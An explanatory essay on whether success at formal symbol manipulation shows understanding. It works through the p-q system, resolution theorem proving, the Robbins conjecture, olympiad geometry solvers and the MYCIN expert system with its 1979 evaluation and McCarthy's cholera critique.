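# Whether Success in Formal Symbol Manipulation Shows Understanding

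## What is formal symbol manipulation, and what could it mean to understand the symbols?

Formal symbol manipulation means making new strings of symbols from old ones by rules that refer only to the symbols' shapes. A child doing long division does it, and so does a computer program that proves theorems. The results are often correct, but philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about what this success shows. Some hold that a program that reliably gets right answers about numbers or chess understands those subjects, at least in part. Others hold that it only manipulates symbols, which have meaning only for the people who read them.

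### The p-q system

A very small example already contains most of the problem. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented the p-q system for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). It has three symbols: the letter p, the letter q and the hyphen. GeoGebra's *pq-System*, a page on a mathematics teaching site, reproduces its starting strings and its single rule:

- Axioms: whenever x consists only of hyphens, `xp-qx-` is an axiom.
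- Rule: if `xpyqz` is a theorem, and x, y and z contain only hyphens, then `xpy-qz-` is a theorem.

An axiom is a string that anyone may write down without deriving it from anything. A theorem is either an axiom or a string that the rule yields from another theorem. The letters x, y and z do not belong to the system; they stand in for rows of hyphens. Here is a derivation:

1. `--p-q---` (an axiom, with two hyphens for x)
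2. `--p--q----` (the rule, applied to line 1)
3. `--p---q-----` (the rule, applied to line 2)

A person can write these lines without doing arithmetic, as long as they can tell a p from a q and add a hyphen in two places. But if a reader takes p as "plus", q as "equals", and each row of hyphens as the number of hyphens in it, the three lines become 2 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 4, and 2 + 3 = 5.

On that reading, every theorem is a true sum. Every axiom has the form n + 1 = n + 1, which is true, and the rule adds one to both the second number and the total, so it turns one true sum into another. The system also produces every true sum a + b = c of positive whole numbers, because applying the rule b − 1 times to the axiom with a hyphens at the front gives that sum.

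Hofstadter pointed out that the same strings fit another reading. If p means "equals" and q means "taken from", line 3 becomes "2 equals 3 taken from 5". The axioms are still true (n equals 1 taken from n + 1), and the rule raises both of the last two numbers by one, which leaves their difference unchanged. This reading is arguably too close to the first, since 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 = 5 − 3 can be seen as the same fact, but a less closely related one is easy to find. If a row of n hyphens stands for 2ⁿ, so that two hyphens mean 4 and three mean 8, and p means "times" and q means "equals", then line 3 becomes 4 × 8 = 32, and every other theorem is a true multiplication too. Some readings fail. If the rows keep their ordinary values while p means "times" and q means "equals", line 1 becomes 2 × 1 = 3, which is false.

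Hofstadter's p-q system is a *formal system*, which consists of symbols, starting formulas (axioms) and rules that produce new formulas from old ones by their shape alone. *Syntax* covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining and rewriting them. The syntax of the p-q system is complete without reference to numbers. *Semantics* covers what the symbols stand for and the conditions under which formulas are true. An *interpretation* assigns objects and relations to the symbols, which makes each formula true or false. The p-q system can be interpreted as addition, subtraction or the multiplication of powers of two. *Soundness* is the property that every formula derived from true formulas is true under the same interpretation.

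The short argument about adding one to each side was a proof of soundness. To give that proof, a person has to compare strings with numbers, and so has to know about both. But someone can apply the rule without knowing about numbers or the proof and still get true results every time. Because soundness makes it possible to be right without insight, a series of right answers is hard to treat as evidence of insight.

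### Why people wanted rules that work without insight

Mathematicians and philosophers deliberately separated the steps of reasoning from their meaning long before computers could carry out those steps. *Formalisation* means stating a problem or a body of knowledge in the symbols, axioms and rules of a formal system, and it served several purposes.

In *The True Method*, a manuscript probably from 1677, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked why mathematicians had avoided the errors of metaphysics and medicine. He answered that mathematicians can test a claim easily because they work with symbols instead of the things themselves. To check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105, one can calculate on paper instead of laying out 365 piles of 1,677 stones. One can then check the result by casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. This gives 3 for 1,677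 and 5 for 365; their product, 15, gives 6, and so does 612,105. The check catches many slips, though it would miss two swapped digits. Leibniz wanted to end disputes in a similar way. He believed that, with symbols equally well suited to all other thoughts, people could settle any question that reasoning can settle by saying "Let us calculate, sir." He always added that experience must first supply the information to reason from.

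He did not expect calculation to replace understanding. He predicted that the new language would silence the ignorant, because a person who wrote in it about something he did not understand would either reveal that his words were empty or learn something as he wrote. That prediction seems too hopeful given the p-q system, since a person can fill pages with its theorems without learning any arithmetic.

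Two centuries later the logician Gottlob Frege had a narrower aim. In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), he wanted to know how much of arithmetic could be derived from logic alone, so he had to make sure that no proof relied on intuition. Ordinary language was too imprecise for that, so he designed a notation to test chains of inference and expose "every presupposition that tries to sneak in unnoticed". Readers can check his steps without insight because he wrote out everything that insight would have had to supply. He compared the notation to a microscope, which is sharper than the eye but unsuitable for most of the eye's uses. Frege thought that Leibniz's universal language was too ambitious a plan to get past the preliminaries, and he recommended developing such languages one field at a time. His formulas also had meaning, since they expressed what he called conceptual content, the part of a statement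 that affects what follows from it.

David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the early twentieth century, went further because set theory had produced contradictions from methods that every mathematician used. In *On the infinite* (1926), he aimed to establish "once and for all the certitude of mathematical methods". *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1927) explains how. Every mathematical proposition becomes a formula, and a proof becomes an array of formulas. Each formula in the array is an axiom, comes from an axiom or an earlier result by substitution, or follows by one fixed step: given S and "S implies T", write T. Hilbert replaced inference from content with "manipulation of signs according to rules", and treated even the signs for "and" and "or" as marks that "in themselves mean nothing".

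This let Hilbert ask about consistency by looking at shapes. His axioms allow every formula, including 0 ≠ 0, to be derived from any contradiction, so to prove mathematics consistent it is enough to show that no permitted array of signs ends in 0 ≠ 0. That is a question about concrete objects on paper, and one can answer it without deciding what infinity is. Hilbert still thought that mathematics had content. He described the provable formulas as copies of the thoughts that make up ordinary mathematics, and he held that a thinker must be able to recognise signs, tell them apart and see their order before any of this can start. The consistency proof he promised was never completed. Mathematics Today's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026) recounts how the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer observed in 1927 that without it formalism had, by its own standards, secured nothing.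 Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 then showed that the proof could not be given in the way Hilbert had planned.

A plainer motive was to save effort. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), Alfred North Whitehead invited anyone who doubted the usefulness of symbols to write out the laws of algebra in words. The formula x + y = y + x becomes a sentence saying that adding a second number to a first gives the same result as adding the first to the second. With symbols, people can make steps in reasoning almost mechanically, by eye, that would otherwise need hard thought. Whitehead considered it a serious mistake to teach people always to think about what they are doing. He held that civilisation advances as the number of important things people can do without thinking grows, and he compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which a commander must ration.

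In the same book, Whitehead describes how eighteenth-century mathematicians calculated freely with the square root of −1 before anyone had said what it stood for, and how some came to believe that meaningless symbols could prove things. He warns that a symbol without a proper definition is "a blot of ink on paper" and cannot prove anything. Those mathematicians had shown only that if some interpretation makes the ordinary rules of algebra true of this symbol, then their conclusions follow. The p-q derivation is conditional in the same way. It yields a truth about sums for a reader who has an interpretation and some reason to think the rule sound under it.

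Leibniz, Frege, Hilbert and Whitehead all assumed that a person who knew what the symbols were for would be involved at the start or end of the process. That assumption is in doubt when a computer runs the process by itself.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

*Symbolic AI* is AI that applies explicit, human-written rules to human-designed symbolic descriptions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, made the boldest case for it in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They traced their idea back to formal logic, where mathematicians had first made progress "by walking away from all that seemed relevant to meaning". They then proposed that machines built on this foundation could be intelligent.

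Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), arranges them into larger structures (expressions), and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. They hypothesised that such a machine has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The means are necessary if every system with general intelligence turns out, when analysed, to be a physical symbol system. They are sufficient if people could organise any large enough physical symbol system further so that it shows general intelligence. "General intelligent action" meant action of human scope, which is behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

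The claim of sufficiency applies only to physical symbol systems, not to every device that manipulates symbols. The p-q system would not qualify, because the definition also requires what Newell and Simon called designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a file name designates a file because the machine can use the name to open the file and change it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. Interpretation in this sense means running a program. Logicians use the word to mean assigning objects and relations to symbols, and a machine may run a program even if nobody has made such an assignment for its symbols.

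Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis that evidence could refute, like the germ theory of disease. It is also a hypothesis about action, since they measured intelligence by a system's ability to reach stated ends despite difficulties. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still wonder whether the machine knows what its symbols are about, or whether it has any subjective experience.

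### Three things "understanding" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a chess program that the computer scientist Alan Turing wrote in 1948 for a "paper machine", which is a person carrying out written instructions step by step. The person need not know how to play chess, or even that chess is involved. A string such as "N–QB7" can mean nothing to him and still be a chess move. The philosopher John Searle later built his Chinese room argument on the same arrangement, with Chinese in place of chess, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. People who disagree about whether anyone or anything in Turing's example understands chess are often using the word "understand" for different things.

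Understanding the symbols can mean knowing what they are about. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. A belief about Paris has it, and so does a wish for chocolate. The man with Turing's instructions lacks this knowledge, since he has no idea that "N" refers to a knight. Evidence that someone has it must come from outside the strings, such as whether he can pick out the knight on a board, or whether what he writes changes when somebody moves the piece. More derivations would not help. In the p-q system, the same lines fit addition, subtraction and the multiplication of powers of two, so they cannot show which of these a person has in mind, if any. It would be informative to see the person put two apples next to three, write `--p---q-----`, and expect to count five.

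"Understanding" can also mean having the abilities that go with a subject. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, defends an account of this kind for mathematics. On this account, it makes no difference in principle whether a student, an algorithm or a neural network has the abilities. Performance is then the right evidence of understanding, provided that it is varied enough. Someone who understands addition can tell without trying out derivations that `--p--q-----` is not a theorem. She can also give change in a shop and add three numbers, which no p-q theorem expresses because each contains only one p. Producing a thousand more p-q theorems would show none of these abilities, since it exercises only one small skill. The man and his instructions in Turing's paper machine can together choose chess moves, but further tests would be needed to show whether they can do the other things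 a chess player does, such as explaining a move or noticing a misprint in the rules.

Finally, the word can mean consciously grasping a meaning. The classic discussion is again by Leibniz, who considered in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684) how people think about a polygon with a thousand equal sides. They use the words for "side", "equality" and "thousand" without going through what each one means, trusting that they could explain them on demand. Leibniz called this "blind or symbolic" thinking and found it in algebra, in arithmetic and nearly everywhere else. He contrasted it with intuitive knowledge, in which the mind holds all the parts of a notion at once. He granted that blind thinking gives "understanding of a sort", but showed that it can also mislead people into feeling they have grasped a meaning when they have not. The phrase "the fastest motion" seems clear, but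 if a wheel turned with the fastest motion, the end of a spoke extended beyond the rim would move faster than the rim, so there can be no fastest motion.

Evidence about conscious grasp is the hardest to find. People can report what they are conscious of, but for a machine we would need a theory of what consciousness depends on, and researchers have not agreed on one. Correct output is weak evidence of conscious grasp, because Leibniz's algebraist writes the same lines whether or not he has their meaning in mind.

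That algebraist also shows that the three do not always occur together. He knows what his symbols are about and has the abilities of an algebraist, yet for most of the working day he consciously grasps very little of what he writes. Turing's man is fully conscious but does not know what "N–QB7" refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if understanding is not tied to consciousness as closely as Searle thought, a program might understand without being conscious, and a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. So when one person cites a program's long record of right answers and another replies that the program has no conscious experience, they may not disagree, because the record is evidence of ability and the reply concerns consciousness.

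A schoolteacher, someone who has never learned to count, and a program a few lines long can all correctly derive the same string, `--p---q-----`. Does a correct derivation show any knowledge of what the symbols are about, any of the abilities that belong to arithmetic, or any conscious grasp of a meaning?

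## How does a symbolic program reach correct results?

The p-q system has one rule, which a person can apply by hand. Programs that prove serious theorems have more powerful rules, but they too compare the shapes of formulas and write down new ones. One of the most widely used rules is *resolution*, which the logician John Alan Robinson published in 1965.

### A proof by resolution

Suppose that Ada is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cleo, and someone wants a program to prove that Ada is a grandparent of Cleo. The program cannot work on these English sentences, so a person first has to write them as *clauses*. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and it is true if at least one of them is true. Each alternative is either a basic statement, such as `Parent(ada, ben)`, or the negation of one. The general fact that a parent of a parent is a grandparent also fits this format,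 because "if P and Q, then R" is equivalent to "not P, or not Q, or R". It becomes "not `Parent(x, y)`, or not `Parent(y, z)`, or `Grandparent(x, z)`", where the variables x, y and z can stand for anyone.

1. `not Parent(x, y) or not Parent(y, z) or Grandparent(x, z)`
2. `Parent(ada, ben)`
3. `Parent(ben, cleo)`
4. `not Grandparent(ada, cleo)`

Line 4 is the negation of the desired conclusion. A resolution program adds this negation to the premises and tries to derive a contradiction, as a mathematician does in a proof by contradiction.

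To apply the rule, the program finds two clauses such that one contains a statement and the other contains its negation. It deletes that pair and joins whatever is left into a new clause. If the two statements contain variables, the program first has to make them identical by putting names or other variables in place of the variables. This matching is called *unification*. `Grandparent(x, z)` in line 1 matches `Grandparent(ada, cleo)` in line 4 if ada replaces x and cleo replaces z. Three steps finish the proof:

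5. `not Parent(ada, y) or not Parent(y, cleo)` (from lines 1 and 4)
6. `not Parent(ben, cleo)` (from lines 5 and 2, with ben for y)
7. the empty clause (from lines 6 and 3)

Line 7 has no alternatives left. A clause is true only if at least one of its alternatives is true, so this empty clause cannot be true. The program then stops and reports success.

The result is trustworthy because resolution is sound. From "P or Q" and "not P or R", the rule produces "Q or R". When the first two clauses are true, the third must be true as well, because R must be true if P is true, and Q must be true if P is false. A false clause at line 7 therefore means that lines 1 to 4 are not all true, so if the three premises are true, the negated goal must be false. The program can apply the rule without this argument, as with the p-q system.

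Robinson also proved a converse, that if a set of clauses is contradictory, some series of resolution steps ends in the empty clause. His theorem puts no useful limit on the length of that series, and when the goal does not follow from the premises, the program may keep producing clauses forever.

### The same proof with meaningless labels

Now replace `Parent` with `G0017` and `Grandparent` with `G0034` throughout, and replace the three people with c1, c2 and c3:

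1. `not G0017(x, y) or not G0017(y, z) or G0034(x, z)`
2. `G0017(c1, c2)`
3. `G0017(c2, c3)`
4. `not G0034(c1, c3)`
5. `not G0017(c1, y) or not G0017(y, c3)`
6. `not G0017(c2, c3)`
7. the empty clause

The program makes the same comparisons and the same substitutions, and it reaches the empty clause after the same three steps. Unification depends only on whether two labels are the same label. (A program that sorted its clauses alphabetically might take them in a different order after the change, but it would allow exactly the same steps.)

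The change matters to human readers because only the first version lets them infer that Ada is older than Cleo, or object if another clause made Cleo a parent of Ada. The program cannot do these things with either version, because no clause covers age or prevents people from being their own ancestors. The second version can also be read as arithmetic. If `G0017(x, y)` means that y is the square of x, `G0034(x, z)` means that z is the fourth power of x, and the three constants are 2, 4 and 16, then the program has proved that 16 is the fourth power of 2.

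In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about suggestive names. He called them "wishful mnemonics" in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", begging the question. He advised naming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone can be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a blog post also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, adds that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed, and that his targets included the labels "theorem" and "is a". Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests, such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", where a high score can lead to headlines saying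 that machines now understand language.

Paine concludes that a program will never understand language as a human does. McDermott's advice is more cautious, since G0034 might turn out to deserve the old name. Relabelling removes one bad reason for crediting a program with understanding, which is that its symbols look like English words. The relabelled program can still prove everything the original could, but relabelling does bear on whether the program's symbols are about anything. If `Grandparent` is about grandparents when the program uses it, something other than the word itself must make it so.

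### Combinatorial explosion

Choosing steps is harder than carrying them out. Even the family example allows a useless step. Lines 1 and 2 also match with ada for y and ben for z, which gives `not Parent(x, ada) or Grandparent(x, ben)`, meaning that any parent of Ada is a grandparent of Ben. This is true but doesn't help, because the premises include no parent of Ada. A program with hundreds of clauses can fill its memory with true but useless results like this.

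Suppose that ten steps are possible at every point in a proof and that the shortest proof has 12 steps. Then there are 10¹², or a trillion, sequences of that length. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs about 12 days to go through them. If the shortest proof has 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and the same computer needs about three million years. This growth is called *combinatorial explosion*. A faster machine hardly helps, because one that is ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time.

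Cutting the number of choices helps much more. Discarding seven of every ten possible steps leaves 3²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, about 3.5 billion, which the computer gets through in an hour. Programmers do this with *heuristics*, rules of thumb about which steps to try first and which to skip. A heuristic cannot make a sound program prove something false, but it can make the program miss a proof by discarding a step the proof needs.

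The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1956, depended on this idea. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived parts of mathematics from logical axioms. The program worked backwards from the theorem towards formulas it already had. One theorem is that if p implies not-p, then not-p. The Logic Theorist could get it from the axiom "if A or A, then A" by substituting not-p for A, then using the definition of "implies" to rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p". Newell, Shaw and Simon gave it the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, and it proved 38 of them. Most of the failed attempts ran out of time or memory.

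Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, built at IBM in 1959, also worked backwards, but it had a more inventive way to discard steps. To prove that two segments are equal, it could try to prove that two triangles containing them are congruent. But six points with no three in a line form 20 triangles, which make 190 pairs, and the corners of each pair can correspond in six ways, so there are 1,140 possible congruences. Gelernter supplied a diagram as a list of coordinates. Before trying to prove a subgoal, the program checked whether it held in the diagram, and dropped it if it did not. This is safe as long as the diagram satisfies the assumptions of the problem, because anything that follows from those assumptions must also hold in the diagram. The program still had to prove the remaining subgoals from the axioms. If two sides were equal in the diagram only by coincidence, the program could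 waste time trying to prove them equal, but it could not use the diagram as proof.

### The Robbins conjecture

The theorems of *Principia* were old, and critics could reply that a program had only repeated what people had already done. In October 1996 a program proved something that people had failed to prove for about sixty years. The subject was Boolean algebra, which describes "or" and "not" in logic and also union and complement for sets. In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington gave three equations from which all of Boolean algebra follows. The first two are x + y = y + x and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

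n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If + means "or" and n means "not", this is a true statement of logic, because "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true exactly when x is. Robbins wanted to know whether all the rest followed from the three equations. According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996), neither Robbins nor Huntington could find a proof, and the logician Alfred Tarski later worked on the problem with his students.

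People did part of the work. Around 1980, Steve Winker proved by hand, using ideas from computer searches, that it was enough to show that some C and D satisfy n(C + D) = n(C). EQP, a program from Argonne National Laboratory, completed the proof. It started with the Robbins equation and the denial of Winker's condition, n(x + y) ≠ n(x), and searched for a contradiction, just as the resolution program did with its negated goal. It worked mainly by replacing equals with equals after unification. The search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory.

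EQP treated x + y and y + x as the same expression and ignored brackets in sums. This saved it from deriving endless rearrangements but greatly increased the number of ways two expressions could match. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which can be done in 1,044,569 ways. A hand-written restriction called "super-0" cut the number to 139. In theory the restriction could have prevented EQP from finding a proof, though Hurd notes that nobody had seen this happen. EQP also discarded equations above a fixed size.

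McCune used EQP's proof to guide a second program, Otter, to a fully detailed version, and a third program then checked every step. The checker was simple enough for people to read through, and it only compared each line with the rules. Trust in the result therefore rests on this small program rather than on EQP. EQP had found a proof that Tarski's students had not, and neither its search nor the check used the fact that + can mean "or".

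### Olympiad geometry

A more recent test uses geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for secondary-school students. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, combines a language model (a neural network trained to predict and produce text) with a symbolic deduction engine. The language model only suggests extra points to add to the figure, and the engine does all the proving.

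The engine has two parts. The first holds a fixed list of rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one", such as the rule that two lines in a plane are parallel if both are perpendicular to a third. It applies every rule wherever it fits, adds the results to its stock of facts, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The second part deals with chains of equal angles, lengths and ratios. It represents the direction of each line by a variable and turns each fact about angles into a linear equation. Suppose that the angle from line a to line b equals the angle from c to d, and the angle from b to e equals the angle from d to f. The equations are

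b − a = d − c and e − b = f − d.

Adding the equations gives e − a = f − c, so the angle from a to e equals the angle from c to f. The engine finds such consequences by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations.

Neither part can add a point to the figure, and many proofs need an extra point. For example, to show that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a student can mark the midpoint of the base and join it to the top. The two halves have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent. Teachers often present such a construction as the creative step in a proof. AlphaGeometry's designers trained the language model on 100 million artificial examples to supply these constructions.

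A system with no learned component can do better. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes HAGeo, a program that replaces the language model with a few hand-written heuristics. HAGeo calculates coordinates for the figure and searches for coincidences. If the midpoint of a segment lies on a circle for no obvious reason, or if three lines meet at one point, HAGeo may add that point. It adds up to six such points and runs the engine. If the engine fails, HAGeo starts again with different points, up to 4,096 times. The program runs entirely on ordinary processors.

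Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, turns a theorem's assumptions and conclusion into polynomial equations and checks by algebra, without geometric rules, whether the conclusion follows. A simple example is the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Let the diameter run from A = (−r, 0) to B = (r, 0), and let C = (x, y) be another point on the circle. The assumption is x² + y² − r² = 0. The lines AC and BC are perpendicular if (x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0, which multiplies out to the same equation. Harder theorems need a long series of eliminations, and the method also works out which degenerate figures, such as triangles with no area, the theorem has to exclude. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it on a laptop. It solved 14 problems within five seconds each and one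 in three minutes, and it ran out of memory on most of the others.

Both groups used IMO-30, a set of 30 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2022.

| Method | Learned component | Solved, out of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | No | 15 | Duan and colleagues |
| Wu's method alone | No | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Deduction engine and Wu's method | No | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
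| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 24 (25 announced) | Duan and colleagues |
| Deduction engine with random extra points | No | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | No | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

Sinha and colleagues report that, on the same problems, the average contestant solved 15.2, the average silver medallist 22.9 and the average gold medallist 25.9. "Gold-medal level" here refers only to these 30 problems, not to the whole contest, which also covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Purely symbolic engines are no longer the strongest solvers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that two systems working entirely in ordinary language reached gold-medal level on the full 2025 contest.

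The most surprising result in the table is that random points and a fast engine solved as many problems as AlphaGeometry's designers had announced, since a judge would naturally take a human contestant's choice of exactly the right point as a sign of insight into the figure. The methods differed more on harder problems. Duan and colleagues assembled 409 problems with difficulty ratings from human solvers and allowed 2,048 attempts at each. Random points solved 204 and HAGeo's heuristics solved 263, while AlphaGeometry, with its search cut down to fit a similar time limit, solved 177. Even with 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved only two of the 22 problems in the hardest group. Good choices of points matter, but on the easier problems a correct choice is poor evidence of how the solver made it.

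All these scores count only problems that someone has expressed in the program's language. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry's original language covered 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The second version, which still relies on language models, raised coverage to 88% and solved 84% of all the problems from those years, up from 54%. Duan and colleagues began with more than 2,000 contest problems and found that only about half fitted their language. Fewer than a fifth passed automatic translation and a numerical check without manual repair.

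### What the program needs, and what it does without

Each of these programs needed a formalisation of the problem before it could begin, and sound rules that were correctly programmed. Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 announced proofs was wrong because one step assumed, without establishing it, that three points lay on a line. They suspect a programming mistake. Proving that a rule is sound does not rule out errors in the code that implements it. Each program also needed a search order good enough to reach a proof before time or memory ran out. People supplied most of that as well, including Gelernter's diagram and the restriction called super-0.

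None of the programs needed access to what its symbols denote. The best candidate for an exception is the use of diagrams. Gelernter's program compared its subgoals with a particular diagram, and HAGeo's engine does something similar when it checks that three points do not lie on one line. This is semantics in the logician's sense, because the coordinates provide an interpretation of the formulas. A defender could fairly say that these programs use a model of the situation as well as the shapes of formulas, much as a student looks at a sketch.

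But the program receives the coordinates as more symbols and handles them by the rules of arithmetic. If c1 has coordinates (0, 3) and c2 has (4, 0), the program subtracts, squares and adds to get 25, the square of the distance between the points. It would do the same calculation if the first number in each pair were a parcel's weight and the second its price.

A supporter of the ability account can accept all of this and still credit the program with some understanding. Avigad writes that, in the outlook of symbolic AI, understanding consists in having the algorithms, symbolic representations and heuristics that make complex mathematical tasks possible. By that standard, HAGeo understands some plane geometry, and the deduction engine without extra points understands less. The limits of a program's abilities are also important evidence by this standard. HAGeo can find a point that lies on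 an unexpected circle, but it cannot start on a problem that its language cannot express.

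## Why does a symbolic system's competence stop where its formalisation stops?

If a geometry problem does not fit HAGeo's language, nobody can type it in, so users notice the limit at once. Medical programs are riskier because users can miss the limit. A doctor can enter a patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results and get an answer even when the program's language cannot express the most important fact about that patient. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, is an example. It was an *expert system*, a program that applies a large stock of specialised rules to match human experts in a narrow field.

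### How MYCIN used its rules

MYCIN could translate its internal code into stilted English, and Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives several of its rules in that form. RULE037 has four conditions:

- "The identity of the organism is not known with certainty", so no laboratory has named it yet.
- "The stain of the organism is gramneg", which means that it does not keep the violet dye in a standard test.
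- "The morphology of the organism is rod", as seen under a microscope.
- "The aerobicity of the organism is aerobic", which means that it grows where there is oxygen.

If all four hold, MYCIN records "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true) that a medical expert attached to the rule. If MYCIN has a certainty of 1 for the stain, 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for the oxygen, it takes the lowest, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8, giving the conclusion a certainty of 0.48. Unlike resolution, rules like this are not sound, because the conclusion can be false when all the conditions are true.

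The program chained its rules backwards, much as the Logic Theorist worked backwards from a theorem. Every consultation began with RULE092, which recommends drugs if some organism requires treatment. MYCIN then searched for rules that could establish this and found RULE090, under which organisms associated with significant disease require treatment. To apply RULE090, it had to establish whether the disease was significant. It used RULE038, under which an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule could determine where the sample came from, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer. That answer settled RULE038, which settled RULE090, and the program could return to RULE092 and choose drugs. A full consultation took 50 or 60 questions, which the doctor answered with single words or standard phrases.

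### The 1979 evaluation

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, tested this method against doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making nine human prescribers. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that one prescriber was a program. The table gives the results from a later version of the paper.

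| Prescriber | Judged acceptable, out of 80 ratings | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 0 |
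| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, so the study shows only that it was about as good as the specialists. That was still remarkable for a few hundred rules. The doctors who had treated the patients also never missed a pathogen, but they achieved this by prescribing less selectively than MYCIN. In eight of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

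Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to MYCIN's thoroughness. Doctors have to think of a disease before they can recognise it, while a program goes through every relevant rule each time. Five of the seven human misses concerned one case of tuberculous meningitis, in which MYCIN applied a rule for a subtle clue, a week of headaches before admission.

The MYCIN study used only ten cases, which the researchers admit is few. A more important limit for this question is that every patient had infectious meningitis, a disease for which people had written rules. The study therefore could not show how MYCIN would deal with a patient whose main problem lay outside those rules.

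### Two weeks of tetracycline

John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes what happens if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then. Cholera kills through loss of fluid, and the urgent treatment is to replace it.

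McCarthy traces the mistake to what MYCIN's variables could stand for. They could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for illness, death, doctors or hospitals. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a part of the same lecture, he adds that MYCIN made no prognosis, so nobody could ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient might go home. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about what each treatment would do, but only the results of their thinking went into the program.

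The program gave no sign that anything was wrong because its output depends only on the symbols it receives. A doctor could give MYCIN identical answers about two patients, only one of whom has lost several litres of fluid since the morning, if none of the questions brings out the difference. MYCIN would then receive the same symbols for both, go through the same steps and print the same advice. Since a warning is also output, MYCIN could warn about both patients or neither, but not about only the one in danger.

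MYCIN did have other kinds of warnings. Bruce Buchanan, one of its developers, wrote in *Research on Expert Systems* (1981), a survey of the field, that MYCIN told its user when too many facts about a case were missing for a reliable conclusion. If a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that was not in its tables, it replied "unrecognized response". McCarthy mentions the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which scientists understood only after MYCIN was finished. In these cases the program compares the doctor's answers with its own lists and finds a blank or an unfamiliar word. The answers about the cholera patient contain neither. Shortliffe saw the difficulty early on, writing that MYCIN's parameters would describe a patient completely if they covered everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present".

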